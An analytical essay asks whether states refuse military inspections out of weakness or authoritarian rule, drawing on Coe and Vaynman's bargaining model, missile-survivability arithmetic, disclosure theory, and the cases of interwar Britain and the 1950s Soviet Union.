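# Whether States Resist Military Transparency Because of Regime Type or Because of Military Weakness

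## The two explanations and how to tell them apart

Military transparency means letting other states learn about one's armed forces by publishing figures, exchanging data with a rival, or admitting observers and inspectors. Deliberately withholding this information is called opacity. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713. Some give each side extensive rights to check on the other. Others require only that governments report on themselves, and many governments refuse to do even that.

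A government that turns inspectors away may be weaker than the state that would read their findings, and may be hiding its weak points out of ordinary prudence. Or it may be an authoritarian government that hides most things from most people and would refuse inspection however strong its army was. The two cases look the same from outside, but they should differ in how the state behaves as it builds up its forces. If weakness is the cause, the state should become more willing to open them to inspection, whereas if the political system is the cause, the buildup should change little.

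The question now also applies to compute monitoring, which means checking how many advanced AI chips a state or company has, where they are and what large computations they run. The old worry that inspections could reveal military secrets also arises with AI, according to an article on the defence site War on the Rocks.

### What counts as transparency

In *Transparency in the arms life cycle*, Hagelin, Bromley and colleagues say that transparency is commonly understood as the release of information by governments. Oliker, Stärk and colleagues (2023), in *Truth or Dare*, also require the information to be detailed, accurate and verifiable. Walker, in *Reflections on transparency and international security*, separates internal transparency, such as what a defence ministry tells its own parliament, from external transparency towards other states. External transparency can be voluntary, through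 treaties and declarations, or non-voluntary (also called unilateral monitoring), when a rival watches by satellite, intercepts signals or sends spies. The dispute over weakness and regime type concerns voluntary transparency, because a state cannot refuse to be watched by satellite. Satellites still matter to the dispute, because a state has less reason to hide what a rival can already see.

Voluntary transparency comes in several forms, which differ in how far they let outsiders in:

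- **Published totals.** A government announces how many warheads it holds or what it spends on its forces, and outsiders mostly have to take the number on trust. The United Nations has had a standard instrument for reporting military spending since 1980.
- **Data exchange.** Governments hand each other figures under a treaty that defines what to count. Under START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, Washington and Moscow exchanged counts of missiles and bombers every six months.
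- **Overflight.** A state lets foreign aircraft photograph its territory.
- **On-site inspection.** Foreign or international inspectors visit a facility under agreed rules. Much of the bargaining is over which buildings they may enter, how often, and with how much notice.

Statements of intent don't fit this list well. Some in China present the country's promise never to use nuclear weapons first as a major transparency measure. Grand finds that hard to accept, because a doctrine can't be verified and may change (*Nuclear weapon states and the transparency dilemma*, a 2003 survey of the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty).

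The forms of transparency also reveal different information. A published total shows the size of an arsenal but not its location. An inspector learns where something is and perhaps how well it works, and may notice whatever else is in the building. This creates what Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call the transparency–security trade-off, in which monitoring that proves a state is keeping its promises may also help the other side in a conflict. A state can therefore accept one form and refuse another, as China did from the late 1990s, when it admitted chemical weapons inspectors but published no warhead total. Researchers testing the two explanations need to specify which form of transparency they mean.

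### The weakness account

On the weakness account, states resist transparency because they are militarily weaker than the rival that would learn from it. Oliker and colleagues argue that revealing weaknesses brings a weaker country only disadvantages. Grand argues that the weaker a country thinks it is compared with its likely opponents, the more it relies on secrecy. On this reasoning, secrecy matters more to Britain, China and France than to the United States and Russia, which have many more weapons than they need.

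"Weaker" can mean two things here. A state may have fewer weapons than its rival, or it may have weapons, however many, that the rival could destroy before they were used. Strategists call the weapons and plans for such an attack counterforce, and they call a nuclear force survivable if enough of it would outlast a first strike to hit back. A state can be outnumbered without being weak in the second sense, which is the kind of weakness that invites attack. CNA's *PRC Writings on Strategic Deterrence* (2023), a study of Chinese strategic texts, finds that most of the Chinese authors it covers argue that China, as a "medium" nuclear power, does not need to match American numbers so long as each side remains vulnerable to the other's retaliation.

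The two meanings of weakness also give states reason to hide different things. An outnumbered state with safe weapons has little reason to hide its total, unless it hopes to look bigger than it is. A state with exposed weapons has reason to hide both where they are and how many there are. If an attacker has located 20 missiles and the owner has credibly declared a total of 20, the attacker knows that one good strike could destroy them all. If the total is secret, there may be five more hidden elsewhere, and five may be enough to deter an attack. Wu's *Certainty of Uncertainty* describes China's deterrent in roughly these terms, as relying on denying the other side confidence that a disarming strike would succeed completely.

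Weakness is relative to a particular rival. Britain and France also have small arsenals, which American precision weapons and missile defences could in theory threaten much as they threaten China's. But both countries are American allies, and Grand points out that they do not see American forces as a danger to their deterrents. It also matters who would receive the information. A published total informs every rival, so a state that is stronger than its neighbour but weaker than a superpower might tell the neighbour things in a bilateral exchange that it would never publish.

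Grand's version is about how weak a state *perceives* itself to be, which is realistic because governments act on what they believe. But if a state's secrecy counts as evidence that it feels weak, the account can never be proved wrong. Strength has to be measured independently of secrecy, for example from force counts, estimates at the time of what would survive an attack, or internal papers.

Two facts complicate the weakness account without refuting it. Deterrence requires some openness, because an enemy has to believe in a weapon to fear it, so even a weak state may want to show off part of its arsenal. Strong states also keep secrets. Oliker and colleagues note that a powerful country may hide capabilities that others could copy or counter, and that revealing the locations of submarines and mobile missile launchers would undermine any country's ability to retaliate. The account therefore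 has to be about which states resist *more*, and what they resist disclosing. Resistance may also depend on who is asking. Marquardt argues in *Transparency and American Primacy in World Politics* that the United States routinely uses calls for military transparency to discipline its rivals. If so, some refusals are a reaction to pressure as much as to the risk of exposure.

### The regime account

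The regime account holds that states resist transparency because their political systems are closed or authoritarian. The account covers at least four mechanisms, which do not all predict the same behaviour.

In a democracy, people outside the government can force it to disclose information. According to a 1998 essay from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, democracy depends on the consent of the governed, and consent "is meaningless unless it is informed". Grand says that checks such as parliamentary control, a free press, academic research and campaign groups produce openness even when governments are reluctant. The pattern in military budgets is consistent with this explanation. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI found that every high-performing democracy published a breakdown of its military budget for 2021, compared with 19% of authoritarian states.

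However, this mechanism mostly concerns what a government tells its own citizens. Auditors can obtain budget figures, but they have no particular reason to want a rival's officers to inspect a missile plant. Democracies can also delay disclosure. *Democracy, Transparency, and Secrecy in Crisis* takes up a suggestion by the political scientist Colaresi that democracies with strong after-the-fact oversight can keep secrets well because they promise to reveal them to the public later. It also notes that direct evidence for greater secrecy in such democracies had been missing.

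Coe and Vaynman compare two imaginary states facing inspection. In one, a free press covers military and political affairs and civilian firms own the sites that inspectors would visit, so a visit reveals little that is not already public. In the other, the government controls the press, and the military runs the sites and helps to keep order at home. A visit there may expose the state's other forces, the condition of its economy, corruption, or splits within the army. The closed state therefore has more to lose from the same inspection. This argument is close to the weakness account because it is also about security, but the risk comes from how much the state has hidden around the site, so a closed state could face it even if it were the stronger side.

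**Fear of exposure at home.** Some military secrets are dangerous mainly because people inside the country could use them against the government. Rulers may worry less about a foreign air force than about plotters who learn how the palace guard works, or a public that learns how badly the generals have spent its money. If this is the main motive, resistance should be strongest at palaces, security services and factories that would embarrass the government, and weaker at sites that matter only in a foreign war.

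A closed state can cheat on an agreement more easily because it is less likely to be caught. No newspaper or opposition party will report the violation, and foreign intelligence agencies see less. Refusing inspectors preserves that option. An open state gives up much less by admitting them, because its rival could already learn a good deal from the news. Coe and Vaynman found that the United States believed its own openness put it at a disadvantage against the Soviet Union, so Washington favoured inspections and Moscow resisted them. This episode is equally consistent with the idea that closed states have more left to lose from inspections.

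Walker supports only a moderate version of the regime account. He expects liberal democracies to be more inclined to be open with other states. But he observes that authoritarian states have repeatedly accepted some transparency when it served their security, and that, judging by history, democracies may not always do so.

### Which cases can decide between them

Combining military strength with regime type gives four kinds of state. The table shows how each explanation predicts they will respond when a rival asks for transparency. "Accepts" means only that the explanation gives no particular reason for the state to resist.

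| | Democratic | Authoritarian |
|---|---|---|
| **Weaker than the rival** | Weakness account: resists. Regime account: accepts. | Weakness account: resists. Regime account: resists. |
| **As strong as the rival, or stronger** | Weakness account: accepts. Regime account: accepts. | Weakness account: accepts. Regime account: resists. |

The best-known examples of military secrecy are weak authoritarian states: Iraq under Saddam Hussein, the Soviet Union early in the Cold War, and China while its arsenal was small. Both explanations predict that these states will refuse transparency, so their refusals cannot show which explanation is right. Suppose a weak dictatorship has a nine in ten chance of refusing inspectors under either explanation. Even a hundred such refusals would leave the odds between the explanations unchanged. But suppose a weak democracy has a nine in ten chance of refusing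 under the weakness explanation and a three in ten chance under the regime explanation. A single refusal would then triple the odds in favour of weakness. Strong democracies are as uninformative as weak dictatorships, because both explanations predict that they will be open, as the United States was about old warhead stocks in the 1990s.

That leaves weak democracies, such as Britain in 1932, strong autocracies, which are scarcer, and states in which one factor changed while the other did not. Comparing a state with its own past keeps geography and administrative tradition roughly constant. China is the obvious candidate, since its nuclear arsenal has grown quickly since 2020 under the same ruling party. The reverse happened in the Soviet Union in the late 1980s, when the political system loosened while the arsenal remained. But relations with the United States improved in the same years,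 and Grand credits the nuclear transparency of the 1990s to that relaxation of tension.

A state that is still building up its arsenal may be more exposed than it will be when it finishes, so a defender of the weakness account could always say that the state is not strong enough yet. The account therefore needs a threshold fixed in advance. The most natural one is survivability. Once enough of the arsenal would survive a first strike, the state's resistance to publishing weapon totals should ease, even if it keeps the weapons' locations secret.

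In weak authoritarian states, records of what leaders said in private and which sites they opened or closed can show why they refused transparency, even when the refusal alone cannot.

Researchers can also use statistics to examine the two factors across many countries. Peace Research Center Prague summarises two studies by Tobias Risse that each examine one factor. One finds that democracies back conventional arms control whoever proposes it, but back nuclear arms control only when democracies lead. The other finds that rivalry with a stronger power discourages lesser powers from supporting arms control. Both factors therefore seem to matter, at least for supporting a treaty, which demands much less of a state than letting inspectors in.

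### Other reasons to refuse

Some refusals have little to do with either weakness or regime type, and bargaining is one possible motive. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* describes a trade-off, which goes back to the strategist Thomas Schelling, between the shared gains from an agreement and each side's wish to hold out for the best terms. A state may refuse inspectors because it expects concessions in return for admitting them. Its objections should then be about those concessions and fade once the other side grants them.

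A state that stops sharing data in retaliation, because its rival stopped or never started, should do so soon after the rival's decision and should offer to resume on equal terms. The Biden administration declassified American stockpile numbers in 2021 but not in 2022. Oliker and colleagues attribute this change to other nuclear powers not following suit, and add that the numbers may also not have shrunk.

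Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval can instead make agreement more likely. When an adversary's politics become volatile, its rivals grow less sure that it will cheat, and a deal with heavy monitoring becomes worth the risk. This complicates before-and-after comparisons, because a revolution may change a state's regime type and make it harder to predict at the same time, and either change could lead to inspections.

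Bureaucratic habit is the hardest rival explanation to exclude because it often accompanies authoritarian rule. Grand expects states with strong central administrations to be less willing to accept transparency, and his examples include democratic France as well as the Soviet Union and China. He adds that democratisation could not suddenly break the habits of 50 years of Soviet nuclear history. If habit is the cause, states should keep secrets that no enemy could use, and the secrecy should continue after both their strength and their regime have changed. Neglect can look much the same from outside. SIPRI's *Transparency in Arms Procurement* found very low participation in the international reporting schemes for arms purchases and military spending, even though many states had the information readily available.

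## Why secrecy can help the weaker side

Suppose an attacker has a 0.9 probability of destroying each missile it strikes. If a state has 20 missiles and the attacker locates and strikes them all, the state can expect two to survive. Now suppose the state hides the 20 missiles among 200 possible sites, and the attacker can strike only 100 sites, chosen by guesswork. Each missile then has an even chance of escaping attack, and the state can expect about 11 to survive. A state with 400 missiles can expect 40 to survive even if the attacker has located every one and has a weapon for each.

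Averages understate the effect of exposure on the smaller state. If five surviving missiles are enough to deter an attack, the smaller state has about a 4% chance of keeping that many when all 20 of its missiles are located, and a more than 99% chance when they are hidden. The state with 400 missiles is almost certain to keep at least five even under full exposure. Exposure therefore deprives the smaller state of its deterrent, even though the larger state may lose more missiles. An attacker with 100 weapons could also fire twice at each of the smaller state's 20 missiles, which would leave an average of 0.2 if the second shot is as effective as the first.

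The state would need 110 missiles for 11 to survive if the attacker had located them all. Hiding its 20 missiles therefore leaves it with as many survivors as building 90 more without hiding any. Secrecy here is a force multiplier, a military term for anything that makes an existing force more effective without enlarging it.

China used secrecy this way on land in the autumn of 1950. Slantchev (2010), in *Feigning Weakness*, recounts how China moved more than 300,000 troops into North Korea while American commanders believed they faced at most about 70,000. The United Nations forces had far superior air power and might have wiped out the Chinese columns before they reached the front. So the troops took mountain roads, hid by day and froze whenever an aircraft passed, and officers could shoot anyone who moved. On Slantchev's reading, China wanted to deter an American advance, but because the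 troops were hidden, Washington saw no sign of mobilisation and took the Chinese warnings for a bluff.

The missile arithmetic gives a state good reason to hide where its missiles are, but much less reason to hide how many it has. If the state with 200 sites announces that it has 20 missiles, the attacker still has to guess among the sites, and 11 missiles survive as before. Disclosing the total is dangerous only when the attacker can use it to confirm that it has found every missile. An attacker that has located all 20, knows it, and can fire three weapons at each has a 98% chance of complete success. If it thinks there is an even chance that five more are hidden elsewhere, its estimated chance of success falls to 49%. If the state credibly announces that it has 25 missiles, the attacker knows it has missed five.

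Publishing a total can therefore help a state that still has hidden missiles and hurt a state whose missiles the enemy has all found. A government may not know which position it is in. According to *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long 2017), the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines in the 1960s and kept this secret. A cautious government might withhold its total for fear that an enemy is secretly tracking its missiles too. This worry should be smaller where the weapons are hard to find. *Seeing Through 'Transparent Oceans'* (Sanchez 2026) finds it highly unlikely that new technology will threaten missile submarines in the coming decades. A state that keeps its warheads at sea can publish how many it has without revealing where the submarines patrol.

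### Coe and Vaynman's model

Two governments might still look for a deal in which inspectors see just enough and no more. Coe and Vaynman built a model that shows when no such deal exists. It has two players. The host might build a new weapon, and the inspecting state wants to prevent this. They are bargaining over something both want, such as territory, and each round goes as follows:

1. The inspecting state either takes a costly step against the host, such as an attack, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own, or offers to divide what is in dispute.
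2. The host chooses whether to open itself to monitoring, then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection leads to conflict.
3. A host that has accepted decides whether to spend money on the new weapon. The attempt may fail. If it succeeds, everyone finds out at once, and the host can demand more from then on.
4. If the attempt fails, the inspecting state has some chance of detecting it. Openness raises that chance. There are no false alarms.

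The argument also assumes that openness can improve the inspecting state's prospects in a conflict and worsen the host's. This assumption creates the trade-off between transparency and security, and the rest of the argument depends on it.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, a host without a deal stays closed and arms. It stays closed because openness would help its rival in a fight. Hiding the arming cannot be the reason, because the inspecting state already expects it. A refusal to admit inspectors is therefore poor evidence of a hidden weapon, although American officials treated Iraq's refusals as such evidence before the 2003 war.

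Either side can break a deal, so a deal has to meet two requirements. The detection requirement, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement, is that monitoring must catch cheating often enough that the host prefers to comply. Otherwise, the inspecting state has no reason to make concessions. The security requirement is that monitoring must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather use the information in a conflict than keep the deal. If it does, the host has no reason to let inspectors in.

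When inspections reveal only whether the host is complying, some deal is always possible, however badly the host wants the weapon. The host can accept as much inspection as necessary without losing anything. Fear of cheating alone therefore does not explain why arms control is rare.

### A worked example

Suppose the disputed good is worth 1 in each round and each round counts for 0.9 of the one before, so the whole future is worth 10. Without a deal, the two sides fight, leaving the inspecting state with 5 and the host with 3 and destroying the other 2. Trying to arm reduces the host's payoff by 0.1 and succeeds one time in five. A newly armed host can expect 8, which is 5 more than the 3 it gets if the inspecting state catches and punishes it.

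The most generous deal the inspecting state would keep leaves it with 5 and gives the host the other 5. From the next round on, honesty is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 to the host. If it cheats, it pays 0.1 and has a 20% chance of getting 8. Otherwise the attempt fails, and the host gets 3 if caught and 5 if not. Writing τ for the chance of detection, cheating is worth

−0.1 + 0.9 × [0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × (3τ + 5(1 − τ))] = 4.94 − 1.44τ.

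This falls to 4.5 when τ is about 0.31, so monitoring has to catch at least 31% of failed attempts. The general condition in Coe and Vaynman's paper gives the same answer. It is

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k,

where δ is the discount factor (0.9), λ the chance that arming works (0.2), S the surplus that a deal saves (2), G the gain from arming (5) and k its cost (0.1). With these numbers it becomes 0.36 + 1.44τ ≥ 0.8.

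The security requirement depends on what the host can expect if it openly expels the inspectors and starts to arm, which is −0.1 + 0.9 × (0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 3) = 3.5. The host will keep the deal only if it gets at least 3.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 3.9, which leaves at most 6.1 of the 10 for the inspecting state. If the inspecting state could get more than 6.1 by attacking while the host is still open to inspection, no division satisfies both.

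Leaks also mean that inspections must detect cheating more reliably. When inspections strengthen the inspecting state, it will accept only a deal worth at least as much as it now expects from conflict. That leaves less for the host, which makes cheating more tempting. The table keeps the cost of conflict at 2 and varies how much the inspectors learn.

| What inspectors learn besides compliance | Conflict value for the inspecting state | Conflict value for the host | Detection a deal requires |
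|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 3 | 31% |
| A little | 5.5 | 2.5 | 37% |
| More | 6 | 2 | 43% |
| A great deal | 7 | 1 | No level is enough |

Suppose inspectors would catch half of all failed attempts in each of two host states. In the first, inspections raise the inspecting state's conflict value to 5.5. A deal then requires only 37% detection, so it is possible. In the second, the same inspections raise the value to 7, and no deal is possible. Better inspectors would not help there, because even certain detection would not meet the security requirement.

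These numbers are invented. Nobody can measure a real government's conflict value that precisely, so researchers have to work from what officials wrote about the risks. The model also leaves out the expense of monitoring, which Coe and Vaynman consider negligible compared with the expense of arming. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), which models a pause in advanced AI development, instead includes the resources that monitoring uses up and leaves the harm to security outside the game.

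### Where weakness and regime type enter

The model has no variable for weakness or regime type, but both can affect the inspecting state's conflict value when the host is open. If a host has 20 hidden missiles and inspectors learn their positions, the number expected to survive an attack falls from 11 to two, and the inspecting state's conflict value rises sharply. A host with 400 missiles would have 40 left even in the worst case, so the same knowledge is worth much less to an attacker.

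A closed political system can also make inspections riskier for the state being inspected, because it keeps other secrets near the inspected site. Coe and Vaynman expect this danger to be greatest at weapons factories, military bases and places that serve the regime's internal security. They contrast a ban on producing nuclear explosive material with a ban on turning it into bombs. Production takes place in a few large plants and is slow and hard to disguise. Work on bombs is small in scale, looks like ordinary explosives testing and could take place at many military bases, so inspectors would have to visit far more places where they might see other secrets. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran fits this pattern, since it provided for extensive monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where explosives testing had reportedly taken place.

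Technologies with both civilian and military uses make this problem worse for any host. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race to build superintelligence, draws on work by Vaynman and Volpe to argue that verification requires more transparency when a technology's military and civilian forms are harder to tell apart.

Regime type also affects how much a rival can learn without the state's cooperation. Suppose newspapers, commercial records and satellites give a 35% chance of catching a failed attempt in an open society. In the worked example, that is enough for the two sides to make a deal without inspections. If the same methods give only a 10% chance in a closed society, a deal there depends on inspectors. The closed state therefore needs more intrusive visits, and it also has more to lose from each one.

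Military weakness and a closed political system can both make a state more likely to refuse inspections, so explaining a refusal requires knowing what the government is protecting. A state that fears for the safety of its missiles would probably accept procedures that keep their locations secret, while a state with many other secrets around the site would probably still object.

In the talks that led to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, Washington first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" and then concluded that it could not accept them on its own territory. The negotiators settled on narrower procedures, including a sensor at a missile factory that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman found from memoirs and Politburo accounts that Soviet political leaders decided their officers had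 been resisting inspections mainly to cover up waste and incompetence. Military weakness does not explain this part of the resistance well, since the Soviet arsenal was enormous both before and after the leaders changed their minds. The resistance looks more like the habit of a closed bureaucracy. But the American retreat shows that a strong democracy can also find an inspection too revealing.

### Does silence give weakness away?

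Coe and Vaynman assume that any information that would help the host is already public, because the host would have revealed it. Economists have taken this reasoning further and concluded that if everyone with good news reveals it, silence must mean bad news, so keeping quiet gains nothing. This unravelling argument goes back to papers by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981 on sellers who know more than their buyers. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) sets it out for firms. The firm with the best news discloses it. The audience then knows that the silent firms have worse news, so the firm with the second-best news discloses too, and so on.

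If the same reasoning applies to arsenals, the state with 400 missiles announces its total so that others don't mistake it for a weaker state. The state with 300 now looks weaker than it is, so it announces its total too, and then the state with 200 does the same. Eventually only the state with 20 stays silent, and others can infer that it has the fewest. If governments behaved this way, secrecy about totals would be useless to weak states.

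The argument assumes that proof is easy and safe to give, as when a firm shows audited accounts. A state that wants to prove it has 100 missiles has to let someone count them, which may reveal where they are. Proving that it has no others is harder still. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) notes a common finding that unravelling fails when the audience does not know how much evidence the sender holds and the sender cannot prove that it has none left. A small nuclear power is in this position. It can display 20 missiles but cannot prove that it has no more, and its deterrent may depend on its rivals being unsure.

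A state may also prefer that its audience cannot tell it apart from stronger or weaker states. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) shows that such a preference makes partial disclosure or complete silence possible. States have good reason to prefer this ambiguity because they address several audiences at once. Disclosing forces large enough to impress an enemy may frighten a neighbour into arming. *Silence is Safest* makes a similar point about firms that are unsure what their audience wants.

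Audiences may not draw the right conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes a laboratory game in which a sender had private information and could disclose it to a receiver. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of the silence unless they got repeated feedback. Governments rarely get clear feedback on their guesses about foreign arsenals, but intelligence agencies employ people to be suspicious, so they may do better than the players in the experiment.

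Unravelling can undermine the weak state's secrecy about numbers, but even complete unravelling would do little to reveal locations. A rival that infers from silence that the total is about 20 still does not know which of the 200 sites to hit.

### What strong states hide

Secrecy is not a reliable sign of weakness, because strong states also have military advantages that work only while the enemy is unaware of them. A new tank is still useful after the enemy has read about it, as Green and Long point out, but a method of disabling missiles by cyber attack may stop working once the enemy finds the flaw it exploits. American submarine tracking also depended on secrecy. After a spy ring told the Soviet Union about it, the United States needed years to recover part of its advantage.

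However, a hidden capability deters nobody. Green and Long (2019) argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that states are more likely to reveal a capability when they could replace it and when they doubt that the rival can respond. Their earlier article has examples of both choices. In the early 1980s the United States allegedly had an electronic warfare programme that could interfere with Soviet command of nuclear forces. It kept the programme secret, apparently because the Soviet Union could have fixed the vulnerability fairly easily. But after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the United States revealed that it could intercept Soviet air defence radio. That capability was not unusual, and the Soviet air defence forces were unlikely to overhaul their procedures quickly.

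States can also reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it works. The United States let the Soviet Union learn that stealth aircraft existed while feeding it false details about the technology. Holmes (2020), reviewing Green and Long's study in *Article Review 145*, suggests that China's navy similarly displays its new destroyers while withholding technical specifics. CSBA, an American defence think tank, also counts China and Russia among the states that disclose selected capabilities, so closed governments do not hide everything.

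In these cases a strong state kept secrets, so secrecy is not necessarily a sign of weakness. But strong and weak states hide different things. The American secrets in Green and Long's examples were mostly ways of attacking or finding targets, while a weak state's most valuable secrets are the targets themselves. Comparing only how secretive two states are overall would miss this difference.

Slantchev goes further and explains why a strong state might pretend to be weak. In the usual theory of crises, a strong state wants its rival to know its strength, since this brings concessions. But the rival may also respond by preparing for war. Suppose a strong state would win with probability 0.7 against an unprepared rival and 0.4 against a prepared one, while a weak state would win with probability 0.3 or 0.2. Suppose also that preparing costs the rival 0.2 of what is at stake. Preparing raises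 the rival's chance of winning by 0.3 against a strong state but by only 0.1 against a weak one, so it is worthwhile only against a strong state. The rival will therefore prepare if it thinks the chance of facing a strong state is more than one half.

Suppose the rival initially believes there is a 60% chance that the state is strong. A strong state can then imitate a weak one two times in three by making the same modest demand. A rival that hears a modest demand now puts the chance that the state is strong at 50% and has no reason to prepare. The strong state gives up some of what it could have gained by bargaining so that its enemy will be unprepared if war comes. Slantchev uses this logic to explain China's secret march into Korea.

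In 1950 China had little air power but a large army it was willing to use, so it could be described as either weak or strong. The weakness account helps explain why China hid columns that aircraft could destroy, but Slantchev's account better explains why it did not show its strength to stop the American advance. China's authoritarian government may also have affected its ability to keep secrets, separately from its motive for doing so. Slantchev argues that open political debate makes it hard for democratic leaders to conceal whether they are ready to fight, so a democracy with the same reason to feign weakness might be unable to do it.

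### Worst-case planning

Secrecy may also make the rival more dangerous, because planners who cannot see a force may prepare for a bigger one. In the example at the start of this section, an attacker that responds by buying another 100 weapons can strike all 200 sites. The expected survivors then fall from 11 to two, the same as if the attacker had known every position. The weaker state still gains something, because its rival had to buy 200 weapons instead of 20. The weaker state can also respond by preparing more sites, if those cost less than the weapons aimed at them.

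Hiding how many missiles a state has protects it less than hiding where they are. A state with 20 missiles whose rival assumes it has 60 may make the rival somewhat more cautious, but it also faces forces built to destroy 60. If its missiles are already well hidden, keeping the total secret adds very little protection.

It is hard to establish how often this happens. In February 2026, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued against unilateral US restraint, citing China's rapid and opaque nuclear expansion, according to an annotated bibliography from CGSR (2026), a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Rubio objected to the expansion and the opacity together, and a published total confirming the growth might have alarmed Washington just as much.

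## Britain in 1932 and the Soviet Union in the 1950s

Britain, a parliamentary democracy, refused to admit military inspectors in the early 1930s, and the Soviet Union, a one-party dictatorship, refused them in the 1950s. Leaders in both countries privately believed that their forces were weaker than outsiders supposed. The regime account predicts the Soviet refusal but does not easily explain the British one. The evidence is also better for Britain, because British officials wrote down their reasons at the time in papers they expected to keep secret, whereas the fullest account of Soviet motives comes from recollections that a deposed leader taped years later.

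### Ships, armies and aircraft

The great powers agreed at Washington in 1922 and at London in 1930 to limit the size, total tonnage and gun calibre of their large warships. Coe and Vaynman credit the treaties with holding back naval competition until the mid-1930s. Neither treaty provided for inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow the work. In 1932 the Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, advised the Cabinet that investigating the number of ships or the size of their guns was "clearly unnecessary". Spies could not detect a ship slightly over its permitted tonnage, but the Admiralty thought a small excess unimportant and expected a large one to be discovered.

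Armies and air forces were much harder to count. A country with conscription could call up trained men within weeks, and a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. British officials remarked in 1921 that conscription gave the French air force a supply of first-rate mechanics, whom it could draft from civilian trades in an emergency. Time magazine later reported that Britain had sold Germany 80 aircraft engines and curtly dismissed a French suggestion that such engines could easily power bombers. Banning the manufacture of all motor vehicles would have made cheating easier to spot, as Coe and Vaynman point out, but the powers would have had to give up civilian cars and lorries too.

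Limits on land and air forces therefore required inspectors, and governments had reason to think inspection could work. Allied officers had supervised German disarmament under the Treaty of Versailles, and the British and French governments both judged that this had succeeded. In February 1932 a general disarmament conference opened in Geneva. It covered land, sea and air forces and drew 59 states, according to JIIA's *国際政治史研究会報告要旨*, a Japanese institute's summary of research on the talks. Without inspection, the French could not be sure that Germany remained the weaker power, so France wanted it in any agreement on armies or aircraft, but Britain opposed it.

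### The bareness of the cupboard

In a 1932 memorandum, which Coe and Vaynman found in the Cabinet papers, the Admiralty objected that inspectors might discover how much war material Britain had in store. Some stocks had fallen "to a dangerously low level", and the Admiralty could accept this only as long as other countries did not know. It added that the stocks of certain materials might reveal parts of Britain's defence preparations.

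Ministers discussed permanent inspection again on 19 June 1933. The First Lord of the Admiralty, the minister responsible for the navy, spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". The committee also discussed the Locarno treaty of 1925, in which Britain had promised to help France if Germany attacked. Permanent inspection would show the French that this promise was worth nothing, by "disclosing the nakedness of the land".

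These papers show a democracy refusing inspection because it felt weak, but its position differs from the one the weakness account usually describes. The British were weak compared with what they had promised to do, and they feared that an ally would notice and that the system of guarantees in Europe would then collapse. France was not about to attack Britain, and Germany, which Versailles had limited to an army of 100,000 men, was much weaker than Britain in 1932. American officials had a more conventional worry that inspection would teach Japan too much about the defences of the Philippines, where the United States was exposed.

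British democracy did bring the issue into the open. Hansard's *Disarmament*, the parliamentary record, shows that in November 1933 the House of Commons debated a motion calling for "international inspection and control of armaments in all countries". Ministers could hardly reply that inspection would reveal how empty the military stores were. The debate pressed the government to defend its secrecy, but it did not end that secrecy or give MPs the information they needed to judge the government's real reason for it.

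Coe and Vaynman blame British resistance for the failure of the attempts at general disarmament. That may be too strong, since Germany was demanding equal treatment and walked out of the disarmament conference in October 1933. Even if the talks would have failed anyway, British officials had already given their reasons for opposing inspection.

The ease of counting ships explains the success of the naval treaties better than the alternative explanation that governments wanted to limit offensive weapons and saw battleships as offensive. In their online appendix, Coe and Vaynman report little support for this alternative in the conference transcripts or in internal British and American discussions. Each state tended to describe the weapons it relied on most as defensive.

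### Control posts and Open Skies

The Soviet Union did not reject every kind of inspection. On 10 May 1955 it proposed a disarmament plan that included international control posts at large ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields. The posts were meant to warn of a surprise attack. Access to factories and other sensitive sites would have to wait until states trusted each other more.

Two months later, at a summit in Geneva, President Eisenhower proposed Open Skies, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would exchange plans of their military installations and let each other's aircraft photograph them. Nikita Khrushchev, by then the dominant Soviet leader, rejected the idea at once, and Soviet officials maintained that the flights would be used for spying.

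The Soviet and American proposals would have revealed different things. A post at a railway junction could show an army massing for an invasion like the German one of 1941, but it would reveal little about how many long-range bombers the Soviet Union had or where it kept them. Aerial photographs would show both.

Washington took an outline of its plan to the United Nations disarmament subcommittee in August, and the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, sent Eisenhower his objections in September. In October the Americans offered to extend the flights to other countries, which would have exposed their own overseas bases, but Moscow still declined. This suggests that the plan's omission of those bases was not the main Soviet objection.

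According to Coe and Vaynman, American officials sometimes proposed inspections they would not have considered safe for the United States, confident that the Soviets would refuse and lose the moral high ground.

### The bombers and missiles behind the secrecy

In July 1955, the same month as the Geneva summit, the Soviet air force flew its new Bison heavy bombers at an air show near Moscow. It apparently had ten and flew them past the stand repeatedly in different formations, so Western observers thought they had seen at least 20. According to CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a history of the episode, American analysts allowed for aircraft under repair or otherwise absent, arrived at a possible total of 40, and then overestimated how fast Soviet factories were building more. Arms Control Wonk (2012), a specialist blog, links the show to a push for higher American bomber production.

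The missile gap followed the same course. The Soviet Union tested the world's first intercontinental missile, the R-7, in 1957 and launched the first satellite that autumn, and Khrushchev exploited both. The CIA (1960) compiled his public statements and found him increasingly confident that the two sides were roughly in balance. The US Air Force's intelligence chief predicted that the Soviet Union would have 50 intercontinental missiles by mid-1960. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, reports that four were in position at Plesetsk, the northern launch site. Khrushchev later called the R-7s "only a symbolic counterthreat".

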